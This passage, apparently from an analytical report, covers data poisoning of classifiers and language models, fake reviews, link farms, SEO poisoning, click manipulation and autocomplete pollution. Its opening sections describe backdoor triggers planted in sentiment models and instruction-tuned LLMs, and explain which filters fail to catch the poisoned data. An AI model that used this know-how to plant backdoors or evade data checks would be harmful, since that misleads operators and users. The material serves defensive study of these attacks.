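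Without an attack, the classifier labeled 4.2% of the negative sentences containing these strings as positive, and its accuracy on clean text was 92.9%. With the full method, it labeled 100% of them as positive and clean accuracy was between 92.2% and 92.4%, even when the attacker had to use IMDb, Yelp or Amazon reviews instead of the operator's data. Training the backdoor without the penalty was less reliable. It also flipped all the sentences with Yelp or Amazon data, but with IMDb data it flipped only 14.5% and clean accuracy fell to 83.1%.

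The attack was less effective against a spam detector. The full method made it misclassify only 57.8% of spam messages, even when the attacker knew the fine-tuning data. An operator can reduce the risk by downloading weights from their original publisher and checking the published checksum, which would expose an altered copy. This doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker.

Older classifiers often reuse only pretrained word embeddings, as Dai and Chen's network did. These embeddings reflect which words appear near each other in the text used to train them, so someone who repeatedly writes "Ploverton" beside words of praise on public pages could move its embedding towards theirs. A classifier that used the embeddings might then treat the name as positive even if every labeled review in its own training data was genuine. Wallace and colleagues cite *Humpty Dumpty* (Schuster and colleagues,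 2020) as an example of planting faults by controlling word embeddings.

### When a large language model does the reading

Many firms now ask a large language model to label each review positive or negative. If a firm never trains the model on its own reviews, the most direct attack in the previous examples no longer works, because 50 fake five-star reviews of Ploverton don't change how the model labels the next complaint.

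A firm that classifies sentiment by prompting a large language model can let strangers supply both text and label without noticing. Prompts often include a few labeled reviews as examples, and this happens if software picks recent reviews and uses their star ratings as labels. Two fake reviews would make up a quarter of a set of eight examples, though they would affect the model only while they stayed in the prompt. Some firms also have a large model label thousands of reviews, then train a smaller, cheaper classifier on the results. Outsiders still write those reviews, although the large model now chooses the labels.

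The large model itself depends on outside data. Its developer usually trains it on instructions paired with good responses, a stage called instruction tuning. Wu and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Wan and colleagues (2023), in which poisoned instruction-tuning examples made a model give the attacker's chosen predictions or responses when a trigger appeared.

Firms that fine-tune a model themselves face a further risk, which Wu and colleagues tested with BenchDoor. They offered the developer a training dataset that improved scores on a sentiment benchmark of tweets. In 10% of the examples, the text was about AI and was wrongly labelled "negative". The trigger was thus a topic rather than a special word or phrase. The table shows the results on a clean benchmark.

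| Model | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy afterwards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56.5% | 73.8% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.0% | 72.6% | 100% |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would have had a good reason to keep the data. Poisoning 10% of the data would be hard for someone posting reviews, but it takes no extra effort for someone who publishes the entire dataset.

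In another version, the attacker poisoned the benchmark's test examples. The developer had a language model write new training examples from them, then removed any that closely resembled the originals. The backdoor still succeeded 100% of the time in both models. Qwen's accuracy rose from 50.5% to 80.5%, but some of that gain is artificial, because repeating the false labels counted as correct on the poisoned benchmark.

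The training method made a large difference. When Wu and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one response over another, the success rate reached at most 30%. They ran each configuration only once, and both models are small by current standards. They also left open whether an attacker could get the same result by placing poisoned text on websites for a developer to collect. Their results are strong evidence that fine-tuning on an unfamiliar dataset is risky, but they don't show that reviews or posts by strangers can affect a large commercial model.

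Attackers can also evade a classifier by altering its inputs. Vitorino, Maia and Praça (2024) tested this on five language models classifying sentiment and found that changing words was more effective than changing characters.

### What filters catch and miss

Text filters usually look for unusual text. The most common measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. Garbled sentences tend to score high, but so do witty or complicated ones. Other filters look for examples with a high loss, meaning that the trained model still predicts their labels poorly. The table compares these and other filters with the attacks described above.

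| Filter | Works against | Fails against |
|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicates | Copies of one review | Fifty reviews in different words |
| Search for the trigger phrase | Poison that contains the film title | Concealed poison without the title |
| Inspect text with high perplexity | 18 of 50 concealed examples, after inspecting 9% of the data | The tweets about AI, none of which it caught |
| Inspect text with embeddings close to those of misread sentences | 42 of 50 concealed examples, after inspecting 22% of the data | Any backdoor nobody has noticed yet |
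| Rewrite the training texts | Rare words and invisible characters | Topics such as AI |
| Remove examples with high loss | None of the attacks tested by Wu and colleagues to any useful extent | The tweets about AI |
| Stop training early | Some of the effect of the film-title attack | Poison that the model learns quickly |

Wallace and colleagues searched for concealed poisoned examples among 6,970 training examples, leaving out sentence fragments. Inspecting 622 in order of perplexity found 18 poisoned examples, while a random sample of that size would have found about four or five. This still meant reading more than 30 examples for each one found. Finding 42 by the closeness of their embeddings took 1,555 inspections and required the operator to know the trigger. Stopping training early doesn't require knowing the trigger, but it reduces accuracy somewhat, and an operator who doesn't know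 about the attack can't tell when to stop.

Wu and colleagues tested rewriting by having three language models reword multiple-choice questions. Rare strings disappeared from all the rewritten examples, and invisible characters survived in at most 0.8%. The topic of AI survived in at least 99.58%, because a faithful rewrite keeps the subject. Rewriting incoming reviews before classifying them would probably also disrupt the rare triggers used by Kurita and colleagues, but it would add cost and might change some reviews' sentiment.

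The perplexity and loss filters failed on the tweets because they flagged high scores, and the poisoned tweets scored low. Their median perplexity was 59, compared with 233 for clean tweets, so their wording was unusually predictable. They also had lower loss after two rounds of training, because the model had learned the false rule so well. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that looking for low scores might work better. But concealed examples like those of Wallace and colleagues tend to have high perplexity, so an operator who doesn't know which attack to expect would have to examine both ends of the ranking.

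For a brand like Ploverton, an operator can instead replace every company and product name with the same neutral placeholder, both in training and when classifying new texts. The classifier then can't learn that one name is good and another bad. This should also disable the film-title trigger, provided the software recognises the title as a name. It wouldn't stop triggers that aren't names, such as the phrase "this talentless actor" or a topic such as AI. An attacker could also get around it by associating praise with a feature that only Ploverton's kettles have.

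## Opinion mining: fake reviews and posts in the material counted

A sentiment report can be wrong even when the classifier labels every text correctly, because some of the opinions may be fake. Suppose a firm collects 200 genuine posts about Ploverton kettles, of which 120 (60%) are favourable. A rival then publishes 50 hostile posts under the names of invented customers. The classifier correctly labels all 50 as negative, and the reported approval falls to 120 / 250 = 48%. Forty-one fake posts would have been enough to bring it below 50%.

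Collecting more posts reduces the effect of the fakes, though a better classifier does not. With 2,000 genuine posts in the same proportions, the same 50 fakes would lower approval only to 58.5%. Counting accounts instead of posts can also help. If the rival used five accounts and each genuine post came from a different person, approval would be 120 / 205, also 58.5%.

Fake praise would have had a smaller effect than fake criticism in this example. Fifty favourable posts would have raised approval by 8 points, to 68%, whereas the hostile posts lowered it by 12. Most genuine posts were already favourable, so there was less room to raise the figure.

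### What each pattern looks like in the data

The signs of opinion spam in the table justify a closer look, but each has an innocent explanation that an analyst should rule out before concluding that a review or post is fake.

| Pattern | Typical signs | Honest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Bought praise | A jump in five-star reviews, then more one-star reviews after the buying stops | A sale or an advertising campaign |
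| Attacks on a rival | Low ratings from accounts that praise one competitor or have reviewed little else | A faulty batch |
| Review bombing | A flood of one-star reviews within days, many about a news story | Customers angry about a real change |
| Reviews moved from another product | Reviews that describe a different item or are older than the listing | A new version of the same product |
| Simulated trend | Many accounts posting similar text at about the same time | An open campaign by real supporters |

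Fake positive reviews can outweigh genuine complaints. The US Federal Trade Commission alleges in a lawsuit that a Chicago company, Premium Home Service, invented local repair businesses and posted five-star reviews to dilute real customers' one-star reviews. If a business has ten one-star reviews, 30 fake five-star reviews raise its average to 4.0, and 70 raise it to 4.5. The complaints are still there, but a report that gives only the average doesn't show them.

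*Online reviews*, from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, describes catalogue abuse, in which sellers take the reviews of a successful product and add them to an entirely different one. These reviews can get past a filter that looks for fake text, because real customers wrote them. Suppose a heater has 20 reviews averaging 2.5 stars. If its seller adds 400 reviews of a phone cable averaging 4.7, the heater's average becomes (20 × 2.5 + 400 × 4.7) / 420, or about 4.6.

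Review bombing is hard to classify because many of the people involved may mean what they write. Posts by people who pretend to have used the product are opinion spam, but posts that openly object to the company's conduct are not. Deleting every one-star review from the week of the bombing would also delete complaints about faulty products. An analyst can instead report the rating with and without the surge of reviews and say what caused the difference.

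Attacks on rivals are difficult to prove for a similar reason. In Digiday's *WTF is AI poisoning?*, marketers describe competitors using bad-faith reviews and forum posts to damage a brand, including in the answers of AI search assistants. According to the article, such campaigns are hard to distinguish from honest criticism, and one marketer doubts that they often work against established brands. These are marketers' opinions, so they don't show how common the attacks are.

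### The market for fake Amazon reviews

The best evidence on paid reviews comes from *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021). The researchers sent assistants into private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers by offering refunds in return for five-star reviews. Between October 2019 and June 2020, the assistants identified about 1,500 products. The researchers then tracked these products' reviews, ratings, prices and sales ranks on Amazon.

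In 2020, He and colleagues found that the market for fake reviews had about 23 active groups on an average day, each with roughly 16,000 members and 568 requests for reviews a day. Multiplying these figures by the number of groups would overstate the totals, because the same sellers and reviewers appeared in several groups.

The products whose sellers bought fake reviews weren't mainly new or badly rated. Only 94 of the 1,500 were in their first month on Amazon when their sellers began recruiting reviewers. The 1,500 products averaged 4.4 stars when the researchers first saw the recruiting, compared with 4.2 for competing products, though some of the 1,500 may already have had fake reviews by then.

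Once recruiting began, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled. The average rating in each week's reviews rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, then began to fall after about two weeks. *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, a shorter account of the same research by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, reports that the average fell from 4.4 to 4.1 within eight weeks after recruiting stopped. One-star reviews became more common, especially for products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when recruiting began. Two months after recruiting ended, more than 20% of those products' new ratings were one-star.

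He et al. conclude that most of the products were poor and that the fake reviews deceived customers. They acknowledge that ratings are an imperfect measure of harm, because some people may give one star to bring down an inflated average.

The effect on sales was harder to isolate because many sellers also cut prices and advertised more. He and colleagues used an unusually large deletion of reviews by Amazon in mid-March 2020. Their comparison group was 74 products whose sellers had started recruiting around that time and so gained few or no extra reviews. They compared these with 1,307 products whose sellers recruited at other times.

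Amazon gives better-selling products a lower rank number, and the percentages here describe changes in that number, not in units sold. After recruiting began, the rank number rose by about 22% in the comparison group and fell by about 16% among the products that kept their fake reviews. The difference between the groups was −0.375 on the logarithmic scale used in the analysis, so the products that kept their fake reviews had a rank number about 31% lower than if they had followed the comparison group (e^−0.375 ≈ 0.69).

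The comparison group was small, and its products were older and had more reviews. He and colleagues matched similar products to reduce this problem. They also repeated the analysis with false deletion dates four weeks earlier and four weeks later and found no difference between the groups, as expected if the deletion caused the original difference. But the real deletion coincided with the start of the pandemic in the United States. The analysis accounts for changes that affected all products in the same week, but not fully for changes in demand that affected some products more than others.

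### What a fake review costs

Most of the cost of a fake review is the product itself. He and colleagues calculate it as

production cost + price × (sales tax + payment fee + Amazon's commission) + any cash for the reviewer

A fake review costs the seller about $19.40 for a $25 product that costs $15 to make, assuming 6.56% tax, a 2.9% payment fee and an 8% commission. Each ordinary sale earns $8 after commission, so the seller breaks even after 2.4 extra sales. If the same product cost $20 to make, the seller would need 8.1 extra sales. Buying fake reviews therefore pays best for goods that are cheap to make compared with their price. The calculation leaves out the risk of punishment.

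A hostile review of a rival's product costs more, because the attacker must pay the rival's full price. The benefit is also smaller, since customers who avoid that product may buy from a third seller. He and colleagues therefore consider such attacks unlikely on Amazon. Sites that let anyone post, such as Larkmarket's partner site, lack this protection.

Larkmarket's purchase rule doesn't prevent paid positive reviews. In the study, 98% of the reviews that Amazon later deleted came from verified purchases, compared with 96% of those it kept. The deleted reviews were also longer on average and had more photos. A report that gave extra weight to long, illustrated reviews from verified buyers could therefore increase the effect of the manipulation.

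### Why removals don't measure what remains

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of the products in the study. The median delay was 53 days and the mean was over 100, while the median recruiting campaign lasted six days, so many sellers had finished recruiting before Amazon acted. Their products also largely kept their improved positions in search results for at least two months after recruiting ended, so deleting the reviews didn't remove all the benefits.

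Platforms publish how many reviews they block or remove, but these totals don't show how many fakes remain. A platform that removes 10 million fake reviews still has about 1.1 million if it caught 90% of them, and 10 million if it caught half.

A rise from one year to the next is equally ambiguous. There may be more fakes, the platform may be catching a larger share, or spammers may be resubmitting reviews that it has already blocked. Totals can also include honest reviews removed by mistake, and they can combine reviews blocked before publication, which misled nobody, with reviews removed after 100 days, which may have influenced thousands of purchases.

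A platform could learn more by investigating a random sample of published reviews, using purchase and account records as well as the text. If 12 out of 400 turned out to be fake, the estimate would be 3%, with a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points. Even this would miss fakes that the investigators failed to recognise, so the true share could be higher. (Screening accounts before they can post is a separate task.)

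### Generated reviews

Language models can write a fake review for almost nothing, but this matters less on Amazon, where the text was never the main expense. In the study by He and colleagues, sellers offered reviewers cash on top of the refund for only about 15% of products, and the average payment was $6.24. A seller who generates the text still needs a suitable account and a purchase. On a site that requires neither, writing convincing reviews may be most of the work.

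Clumsy writing has become a less reliable sign of a fake review. Yang and colleagues, who generate reviews to manipulate recommenders, say that reviews written with GPT-2, an early language model, were often repetitive, illogical or factually wrong. They designed their newer method to avoid these faults. A moderator who looks for such faults may miss well-written fake reviews and remove honest ones by people who write badly.

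A detector can do well in a test and still make many mistakes in use. Suppose it catches 80% of generated reviews and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. In a test with 500 of each, it flags 400 generated and 25 human reviews, so 94% of its flags are correct. On a site with 500 generated reviews among 10,000, it flags 400 generated and 475 human reviews, so most of its flags are wrong. An operator therefore needs to know the proportion of generated reviews in the test as well as the detector's accuracy.

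Detecting generated text doesn't reliably identify false opinions. An honest customer may use a language model to tidy up a complaint, and the reviewers whom He and colleagues studied were real people paid to give five stars. Purchase records, payments and links between accounts can be better evidence than the wording.

### Planted reviews in automatic summaries

Some shops use a language model to summarise a product's reviews. A few fake reviews can affect such a summary much more than they affect the star average, depending on which reviews the model receives.

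Suppose a kettle has 800 genuine reviews averaging 4.5 stars, and a rival adds four one-star reviews claiming that the handle melts. The average falls by less than 0.02. But if the shop's model summarizes only the 20 newest reviews, and the four fakes are among them, they make up 20% of its input. The summary could then include a warning that "some customers" report melting handles, without mentioning that only four of the 804 reviews do.

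If the shop chose 20 reviews at random instead, the sample would have only about a 10% chance of including any of the fakes. The shop could also count how many reviews make each claim and show the number beside it. A random sample might miss a genuine but rare safety problem, though, so staff should still check reports of danger separately.

### Social posts and trading signals

Brand-monitoring tools measure how often people mention a company and how favourable the posts are. A simulated trend can distort both. If a brand normally gets 40 mentions a day, 200 fake accounts posting once each in a day raise the count to 240, six times the usual number.

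Trading signals based on social posts often react to sudden changes. Suppose a program sells when today's approval differs from the usual 60% by more than two standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 4 percentage points, the 50 hostile posts from the Ploverton example would lower approval by 12 points, or three standard deviations, and trigger a sale. A trader can reduce this risk by requiring confirmation from another source, such as sales figures or a company announcement.

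The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in April 2026 that TruHeight, a seller of children's supplements, used automated profiles posing as real people to post software-generated comments on its Facebook and Instagram pages. The FTC also alleged that employees had written several thousand five-star reviews on the company's website. A monitoring tool that counted this material would have overstated customers' enthusiasm.

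The case doesn't show that any tool did so. TruHeight settled, and the FTC's announcement includes no measurement of the comments' effect on sales or on any sentiment report. The comments were on the company's own pages, which an analyst could exclude from a count of independent opinion. The case also doesn't concern financial markets, so it isn't evidence that fake posts can move a share price.

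### Rules and early enforcement

A US rule against fake reviews took effect on 21 October 2024, according to Mondaq's *Five Stars, Zero Tolerance*. Under the rule, described in the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission announces final rule banning fake reviews testimonials* (2024), businesses may not create or sell reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product, including AI-generated fakes. They also may not buy such reviews if they knew or should have known the reviews were fake.

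The rule also bans payments that depend on a review being positive or negative. It prohibits selling or buying fake followers and views for commercial purposes if the buyer knew or should have known they were fake. A site that hides reviews because they are negative may not claim to show all or most of the reviews it received. Operators who remove suspected spam should therefore record reasons other than a low rating.

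The FTC began enforcing the Consumer Review Rule in December 2025 by warning ten companies about possible violations, which can cost up to $53,088 each, according to Mondaq's *FTC Warns Companies Of Potential Violations Of The Consumer Review Rule*. The TruHeight settlement followed, with a final order that imposed a $4 million judgment. Because the company and its two principals couldn't afford the full amount, the FTC agreed to suspend part of it once they had paid $750,000. The lawsuit against Premium Home Service came on 11 May 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ continue focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*.

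According to Legal 500's *FTC's Actions Against Fake Reviews In GovAssist And Digital Forensics* (2026), the rule's fake-review provisions cover only those who wrote, created, bought or sold the reviews, not everyone who benefits from them. When the FTC sued GovAssist in October 2026 over alleged fake reviews on another company's site, the complaint didn't identify who had produced them. The FTC therefore relied on its general power to act against deception.

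In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews since April 2025. Google and Amazon gave undertakings on fake reviews after investigations under older law. Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that Google promised in January 2025 to improve its processes against fake reviews and to penalise businesses that benefit from them. Amazon's undertakings of June 2025 also cover catalogue abuse. Digital Policy Alert's *Competition and Markets Authority accepts Amazon's commitments to tackle fake reviews* reports that they include performance targets for finding and removing it, and measures to make suspicious reviews less visible.

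The CMA also examined more than 100 publishers of reviews and sent advisory letters to 54 firms. Taylor Wessing says 90% of those firms made changes, though this doesn't show whether their sites now have fewer fakes. On 27 March 2026 the CMA opened its first formal fake-review cases under the new act, which could lead to fines of up to 10% of global turnover, according to TLT's *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews* (2026). It had not then decided whether any of the businesses had broken the law (Wiggin, 2026).

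UK law also places a duty on businesses that only publish reviews. Cripps' *Fake reviews* (2026) says that they must act to prevent fakes and could be liable even for those that other people posted without their knowledge. If Larkmarket served UK customers, it might share responsibility for the reviews it imported from its partner.

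## Web search: false links, clicks and queries

False links, clicks and searches can change whether people find a product's page, whereas fake reviews change what they read about the product. Search engines rank pages using several kinds of evidence, almost all of it from strangers. Attackers forge each kind differently, so search engines have needed a different defense for each.

### Links and PageRank

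A link suggests that someone thought the linked page was worth visiting. Brin and Page, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, the paper that presented Google, turned this idea into a score called PageRank. If pages T1 to Tn link to page A, then

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn)]

C(T) is the number of links on page T, so each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to. The damping factor d is usually 0.85. Brin and Page imagine a surfer who keeps clicking on links but sometimes gets bored and starts again on a random page. A page that the surfer visits often has a high PageRank. In this form of the equation, the average PageRank is 1, as long as every page links to at least one other.

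The weak point is the term (1 − d), which gives every page 0.15 just for existing. A link farm collects these small amounts. Suppose a spammer makes 1,000 pages that link only to a target page, the target links back to all of them, and nobody else links to any of the pages. Then

farm page = 0.15 + 0.85 × target / 1,000

target = 0.15 + 0.85 × 1,000 × farm page

Substituting the first equation into the second gives target = 127.65 + 0.7225 × target, so the target scores 127.65 / 0.2775 = 460. That is 460 times the average page's score, although no page outside the farm links to it. Each farm page scores only 0.54. The 1,001 pages together score 1,001, the same as 1,001 average pages, so the farm moves score to the target without increasing the total.

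*Link Spam Alliances* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) proves that no other arrangement of links within a single farm gives the target a higher score. It also shows that two spammers can both gain by connecting their farms. The table applies these results to farms of 1,000 pages.

| Arrangement | Each target's score | Each farm page's score |
|---|---|---|
| The target links to nothing | 128 | 0.15 |
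| The target links back to its farm pages | 460 | 0.54 |
| Two targets link only to each other | 851 | 0.15 |

The two connected targets do better because each passes its score to the other and none to the farm pages. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina say that spammers were already using all of these structures. Their regularity makes them easier for a defender to spot, since 1,000 pages that each have a single link to the same place look odd. A spammer can disguise the farm by linking to ordinary sites, but those links give away part of the score.

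### Bought links and Google bombs

One link from a well-connected page can raise a target's score as much as many farm pages. If a page scores 100 and has ten links, each link passes on 0.85 × 100 / 10 = 8.5. When the target belongs to a farm and links back to the farm's other pages, part of that 8.5 keeps returning to the target, so its score rises by 8.5 / 0.2775, or about 31. The spammer would need about 67 more farm pages for the same gain.

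Spammers post links on unmoderated message boards or pay site owners for them. Paid links are harder to detect than link farms because they appear on real sites with real readers. Google asks owners to mark paid links in the page's code so that it can discount them, but owners who sell links to influence rankings have a reason not to.

Besides using links to score pages, Brin and Page credited the text of a link to the page it led to, because other people often describe a page more accurately than its author does. A page could therefore rank for words that it didn't contain. In a Google bomb, many people exploit this by linking the same phrase to the same page. In the best-known case, from 2003, bloggers linked the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's official biography until it was Google's top result for the phrase. They had little competition, because few other pages had links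 with those words. Google changed its algorithm in 2007 to limit such effects.

Google bombs raise the same difficulty as review bombing. The bloggers were real people expressing a real opinion, but the algorithm wrongly treated their links as evidence of a page's relevance.

### Spreading trust from vetted sites

An engine can counter link farms, which collect the 0.15 that every page receives, by no longer giving it to every page. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) proposed giving a starting score only to sites that a person had vetted. TrustRank then spreads this score along links as PageRank does. Each site divides its score among the sites it links to, and some is lost at every step. The method relies on the observation that good sites seldom link to bad ones.

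The 1,000-page farm would get no trust. If one trusted site linked to the target by mistake, the links between the target and its farm pages would still multiply the trust from that site by 3.6. But adding more farm pages would no longer help, because they would have no trust of their own to add.

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on 31 million sites from the search engine AltaVista's August 2003 index. To reduce the number of sites they had to vet, they looked for ones that led to many others through chains of links. The top candidates included a lot of spam, partly because spammers had copied an entire web directory, so the researchers dropped every candidate that the major directories didn't list. They examined 1,250 of the rest and accepted 178, all with a clearly identifiable owner such as a university, a government body or a company.

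The researchers then sorted the sites into 20 groups by PageRank, checked 50 from each, and could classify 748 of the 1,000. Almost 20% of the classified sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam, as were half of those in the ninth and tenth. When they regrouped the sites by TrustRank, the top five groups contained virtually no spam. Spam sites from the second PageRank group fell seven groups on average.

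One of the researchers judged which sites were spam, and the team acknowledges the risk of bias. TrustRank also cannot assess a site that no one links to, and more than a third of the 31 million sites had no such links. An honest new site would start with a trust score of zero, the same as a link farm. Spammers can also earn trust by publishing something useful that owners of good sites will link to, such as copies of software manuals, and hiding links to their spam among the pages.

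### Page text, cloaking and SEO poisoning

The words on a page are the most direct evidence of its subject, but the page's owner chooses them. Early spammers added thousands of keywords in a colour that made them invisible to readers. Brin and Page found that any text not shown to users attracted abuse, and they gave larger and bolder words more weight. (Search by embeddings is open to a different trick, in which an attacker writes a passage to lie close to many queries.)

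Cloaking is when a website detects a search engine's crawler and shows it a different page from the one visitors get, which prevents the search engine from judging the page by what readers see. It is one of the main tools of SEO poisoning, in which attackers get pages to rank for chosen searches and send people who click on them to malware or fraud.

*Explaining poisoned SERP* (Rijo, 2026) describes the usual way of poisoning a search engine results page (SERP). Attackers break into a legitimate website and add pages that target narrow searches with little competition. These pages benefit from the site's established ranking. In 2021 the security company Sophos found that the website of a Canadian medical practice ranked first on Google for a particular type of real estate agreement. The site was part of an operation called Gootloader, which Sophos estimated was using about 400 hacked servers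 at a time.

Code on the hacked sites checked whether a visitor had arrived from Google and was new to the site. If so, the visitor saw a fake discussion that repeated the search terms and offered a download containing malware. Everyone else saw filler text. An owner who typed in the site's address would therefore miss the fake discussion, and an investigator might see it only once. A useful test is to open the page through a search result, from an IP address new to the site, and compare it with the copy the crawler received.

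Breaking into the medical practice's website is hacking, but the effect on Google is data poisoning, because Google's systems were intact and ranked a page that someone had planted for them to index.

Attackers can also use throwaway sites. According to Rijo, Microsoft reported in May 2026 that it had found more than 150 fake download sites for computer utilities since March. Each provided the genuine program together with a malicious file, so users got a working program and had little reason to be suspicious.

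It is hard to measure how common SEO poisoning is. Google analysed 240 million web pages over 13 months and identified over 11,000 domains that spread fake antivirus programs, according to figures that Niels Provos of Google gave in April 2010. These made up about 15% of the malware domains it detected in that period. This count shows that the fraud was widespread, but not how often it reached people through search. The security company Websense came closer to measuring that when it found malicious links among the top 100 results for 22.4% of the Google searches it tracked from June 2010, up from 13.7% in the second half of 2009. Few people look through 100 results, however, so the share of searchers who saw a malicious link was probably much lower.

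Rijo reports that in December 2025 a group called Black Cat pushed fake installers for Chrome and Notepad++, a text editor, to the top of Microsoft's Bing. China's national internet emergency centre and the security company ThreatBook attributed to the group about 277,800 computers compromised in China between 7 and 20 December. Some of these may have been infected in ways other than through the Bing results.

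Google's spam policies prohibit cloaking and cover four forms of hacked content, including injected pages and redirects. Removing such pages from the index doesn't stop criminals who buy search ads for fake sites, because those ads don't depend on ranking. A company investigating a fraudulent result should first check whether it was an ad.

### What clicks measure

Clicks show a search engine which results people chose after seeing the alternatives. According to a passage quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, the court in the US antitrust case found that Google relies on data about its users throughout its search system, both to collect pages and to order results. One part of that system, Navboost, uses 13 months of clicks. These findings show that clicks matter to Google's rankings, but not that an outsider can supply enough false ones to change them.

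A search engine can't judge a result by its click count alone, because people look at the top result more often than at lower ones. Suppose everyone looks at the first result but only 40% look at the fifth. If the fifth result gets 12 clicks in 100 searches, about 40 people looked at it, so its estimated appeal is 12 / 40, or 30%. This correction helps good pages that start low down, but it also increases the effect of false clicks. One extra click raises the fifth result's estimated appeal by 2.5 percentage points, compared with one point for the first result.

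Suppose that in 100 genuine searches, 30 people click on a rival's page and 10 on the target. Ignoring the effect of position, an attacker who runs 21 more searches and clicks only on the target puts it ahead by 31 clicks to 30. With 10,000 genuine searches in the same proportions, the attacker would need 2,001. Rare searches are therefore easier to manipulate, much as new items are in recommender systems.

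### False clicks on rankers that learn online

Some rankers update after every search instead of at the next training run. Researchers usually model them as bandits, programs that must choose between options that have done well and options with little data. A common type called UCB scores each result by adding a bonus for uncertainty to its average click rate, then shows the results with the highest scores. The bonus shrinks as the ranker shows the result more often.

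In *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who sees every list and every click, and can change the clicks before the ranker receives them. The attacker erases clicks on rival pages until their recorded click rates fall below the target page's. The ranker then shows the rivals less often, so there are fewer and fewer clicks to erase.

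In the simplest version, the ranker shows one result per search. If there is one rival and the attacker aims to keep its click rate 0.1 below the target's, the ranker shows the rival, with high probability, at most

1 + (3 / 0.1²) × ln(number of searches)

times. For 100,000 searches this is about 3,455, so the target appears in at least 96.5% of them. For a million searches the limit rises only to about 4,146. Ten times as much traffic gives the rival only 20% more appearances.

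Zuo and colleagues extended the attack to ranked lists. They simulated 100,000 rounds with 16 invented items and another 100,000 with 100 items based on MovieLens data. Their attack promoted the target about as well as a cruder one that erased as many clicks as it could outside a chosen set of items, but it changed 50% fewer clicks on the invented data and 40% fewer on the MovieLens data.

*Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models* (2023) also attacked rankers by changing clicks, and tested its methods on synthetic and real-world data. According to the paper, an attacker who doesn't know how users browse a list has trouble controlling the ranker precisely.

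These attacks would be much harder to carry out on a real search engine than their success rates suggest. To erase a genuine user's click, an attacker would have to intercept it on its way to the engine, since a click farm can only add clicks. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of earlier bandit research in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*. Their attacker can insert only a limited number of plausible false records, and only at certain times. They prove that this attacker can still make some bandit algorithms choose the target nearly every time, and that the amount of manipulation needed grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Their result removes the least realistic assumption, that an attacker can alter genuine feedback, but it concerns bandit algorithms in general, not web search.

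A commercial engine also has defences that the simulations leave out. It can discard clicks from suspicious accounts before any model learns from them, and it uses links, text and other evidence as well as clicks to rank pages. Xing and colleagues changed Google results in 2013, but only for the users whose histories they had polluted. A page that rises after someone buys clicks might have risen anyway, so to show that false clicks change everyone's results, researchers would have to pick a set of searches, send false clicks to a random half and compare the rankings with the other half. The engine's staff could run this experiment on a private copy of the engine without affecting users.

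*Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (Xie, Wang and Chen, 2025) proposes ranking algorithms designed to withstand false feedback. It assumes that users read down a list and click the first attractive result. Regret is the number of clicks a ranker loses compared with always showing the best list. Without an attack, the algorithms' regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of searches, but under attack it rises in proportion to the amount of false feedback.

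In *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption*, Ghaffari and Sitaraman (2025) replace the ordinary average of clicks with an average of medians, which filters out extreme values. They say this doesn't worsen performance when there is no attack, though regret still grows with the amount of corruption. A robust algorithm therefore limits the damage from each false click, but the operator still has to limit how many there are.

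False clicks may also spread from one search engine to another. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta largely agreed with the US government that Google needed to share its search index and user data, according to Courthouse News. A rival engine trained on such data could learn from any false clicks that Google's filters had missed, and it might lack the account records needed to find them.

### Queries and search suggestions

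Search suggestions, also called autocomplete, are meant to show what other people are looking for, so an attacker can influence them just by searching. *Game of Missuggestions* (Wang, Mi and colleagues, 2018) describes this method as polluting search logs. The attacker wants people who type a common phrase, such as a type of product, to see a suggestion that adds a particular company's name.

Suppose the least popular suggestion for "best kettle" gets 300 searches a day. If the engine ranked suggestions only by number of searches, 301 false searches a day for "best kettle Ploverton" would replace it. If 20,000 people a day then started typing "best kettle" and 2% chose the new suggestion, they would add 400 genuine searches. The suggestion might then remain even if the attacker stopped. Deleting the false searches wouldn't end this feedback loop, which is like the one on Larkmarket's "also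 viewed" lists.

*Game of missuggestions* (2018), a blog post about the study, says that generating fake searches is much easier than building pages that rank highly. But companies that sell manipulated search suggestions usually do more than change the suggestion. According to *Some Browser AutoComplete Search Results May Be Polluted*, a forum post that reports the study's findings, they then manipulate the results that appear when someone selects it.

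Wang and colleagues built Sacabuche, a tool that finds manipulated search suggestions by analysing their meaning. According to the forum post, they found that one in every 200 Google suggestions was manipulated. If these were spread evenly, about 5% of lists of ten would contain at least one. They probably cluster around searches that are worth money, so some users would see many and others none. The figure is from 2018, so it isn't a current estimate, and it covers only suggestions that the tool could recognise.

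People can also attack search suggestions to remove them. AlgorithmWatch's *Ten years on, search auto-complete still suggests slander and disinformation* reports that some companies use low-paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to run searches that push down unflattering suggestions. Because people type these searches by hand, a filter that detects automated searches would probably miss them. Counting each person once would help against someone who repeats a search 300 times, but less against 300 workers who each search once. An engine can also check the results that a suggestion leads to. A sudden rise in searches for an obscure company is more suspicious if the results are all new pages that praise it.

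### Learned faults and false inputs

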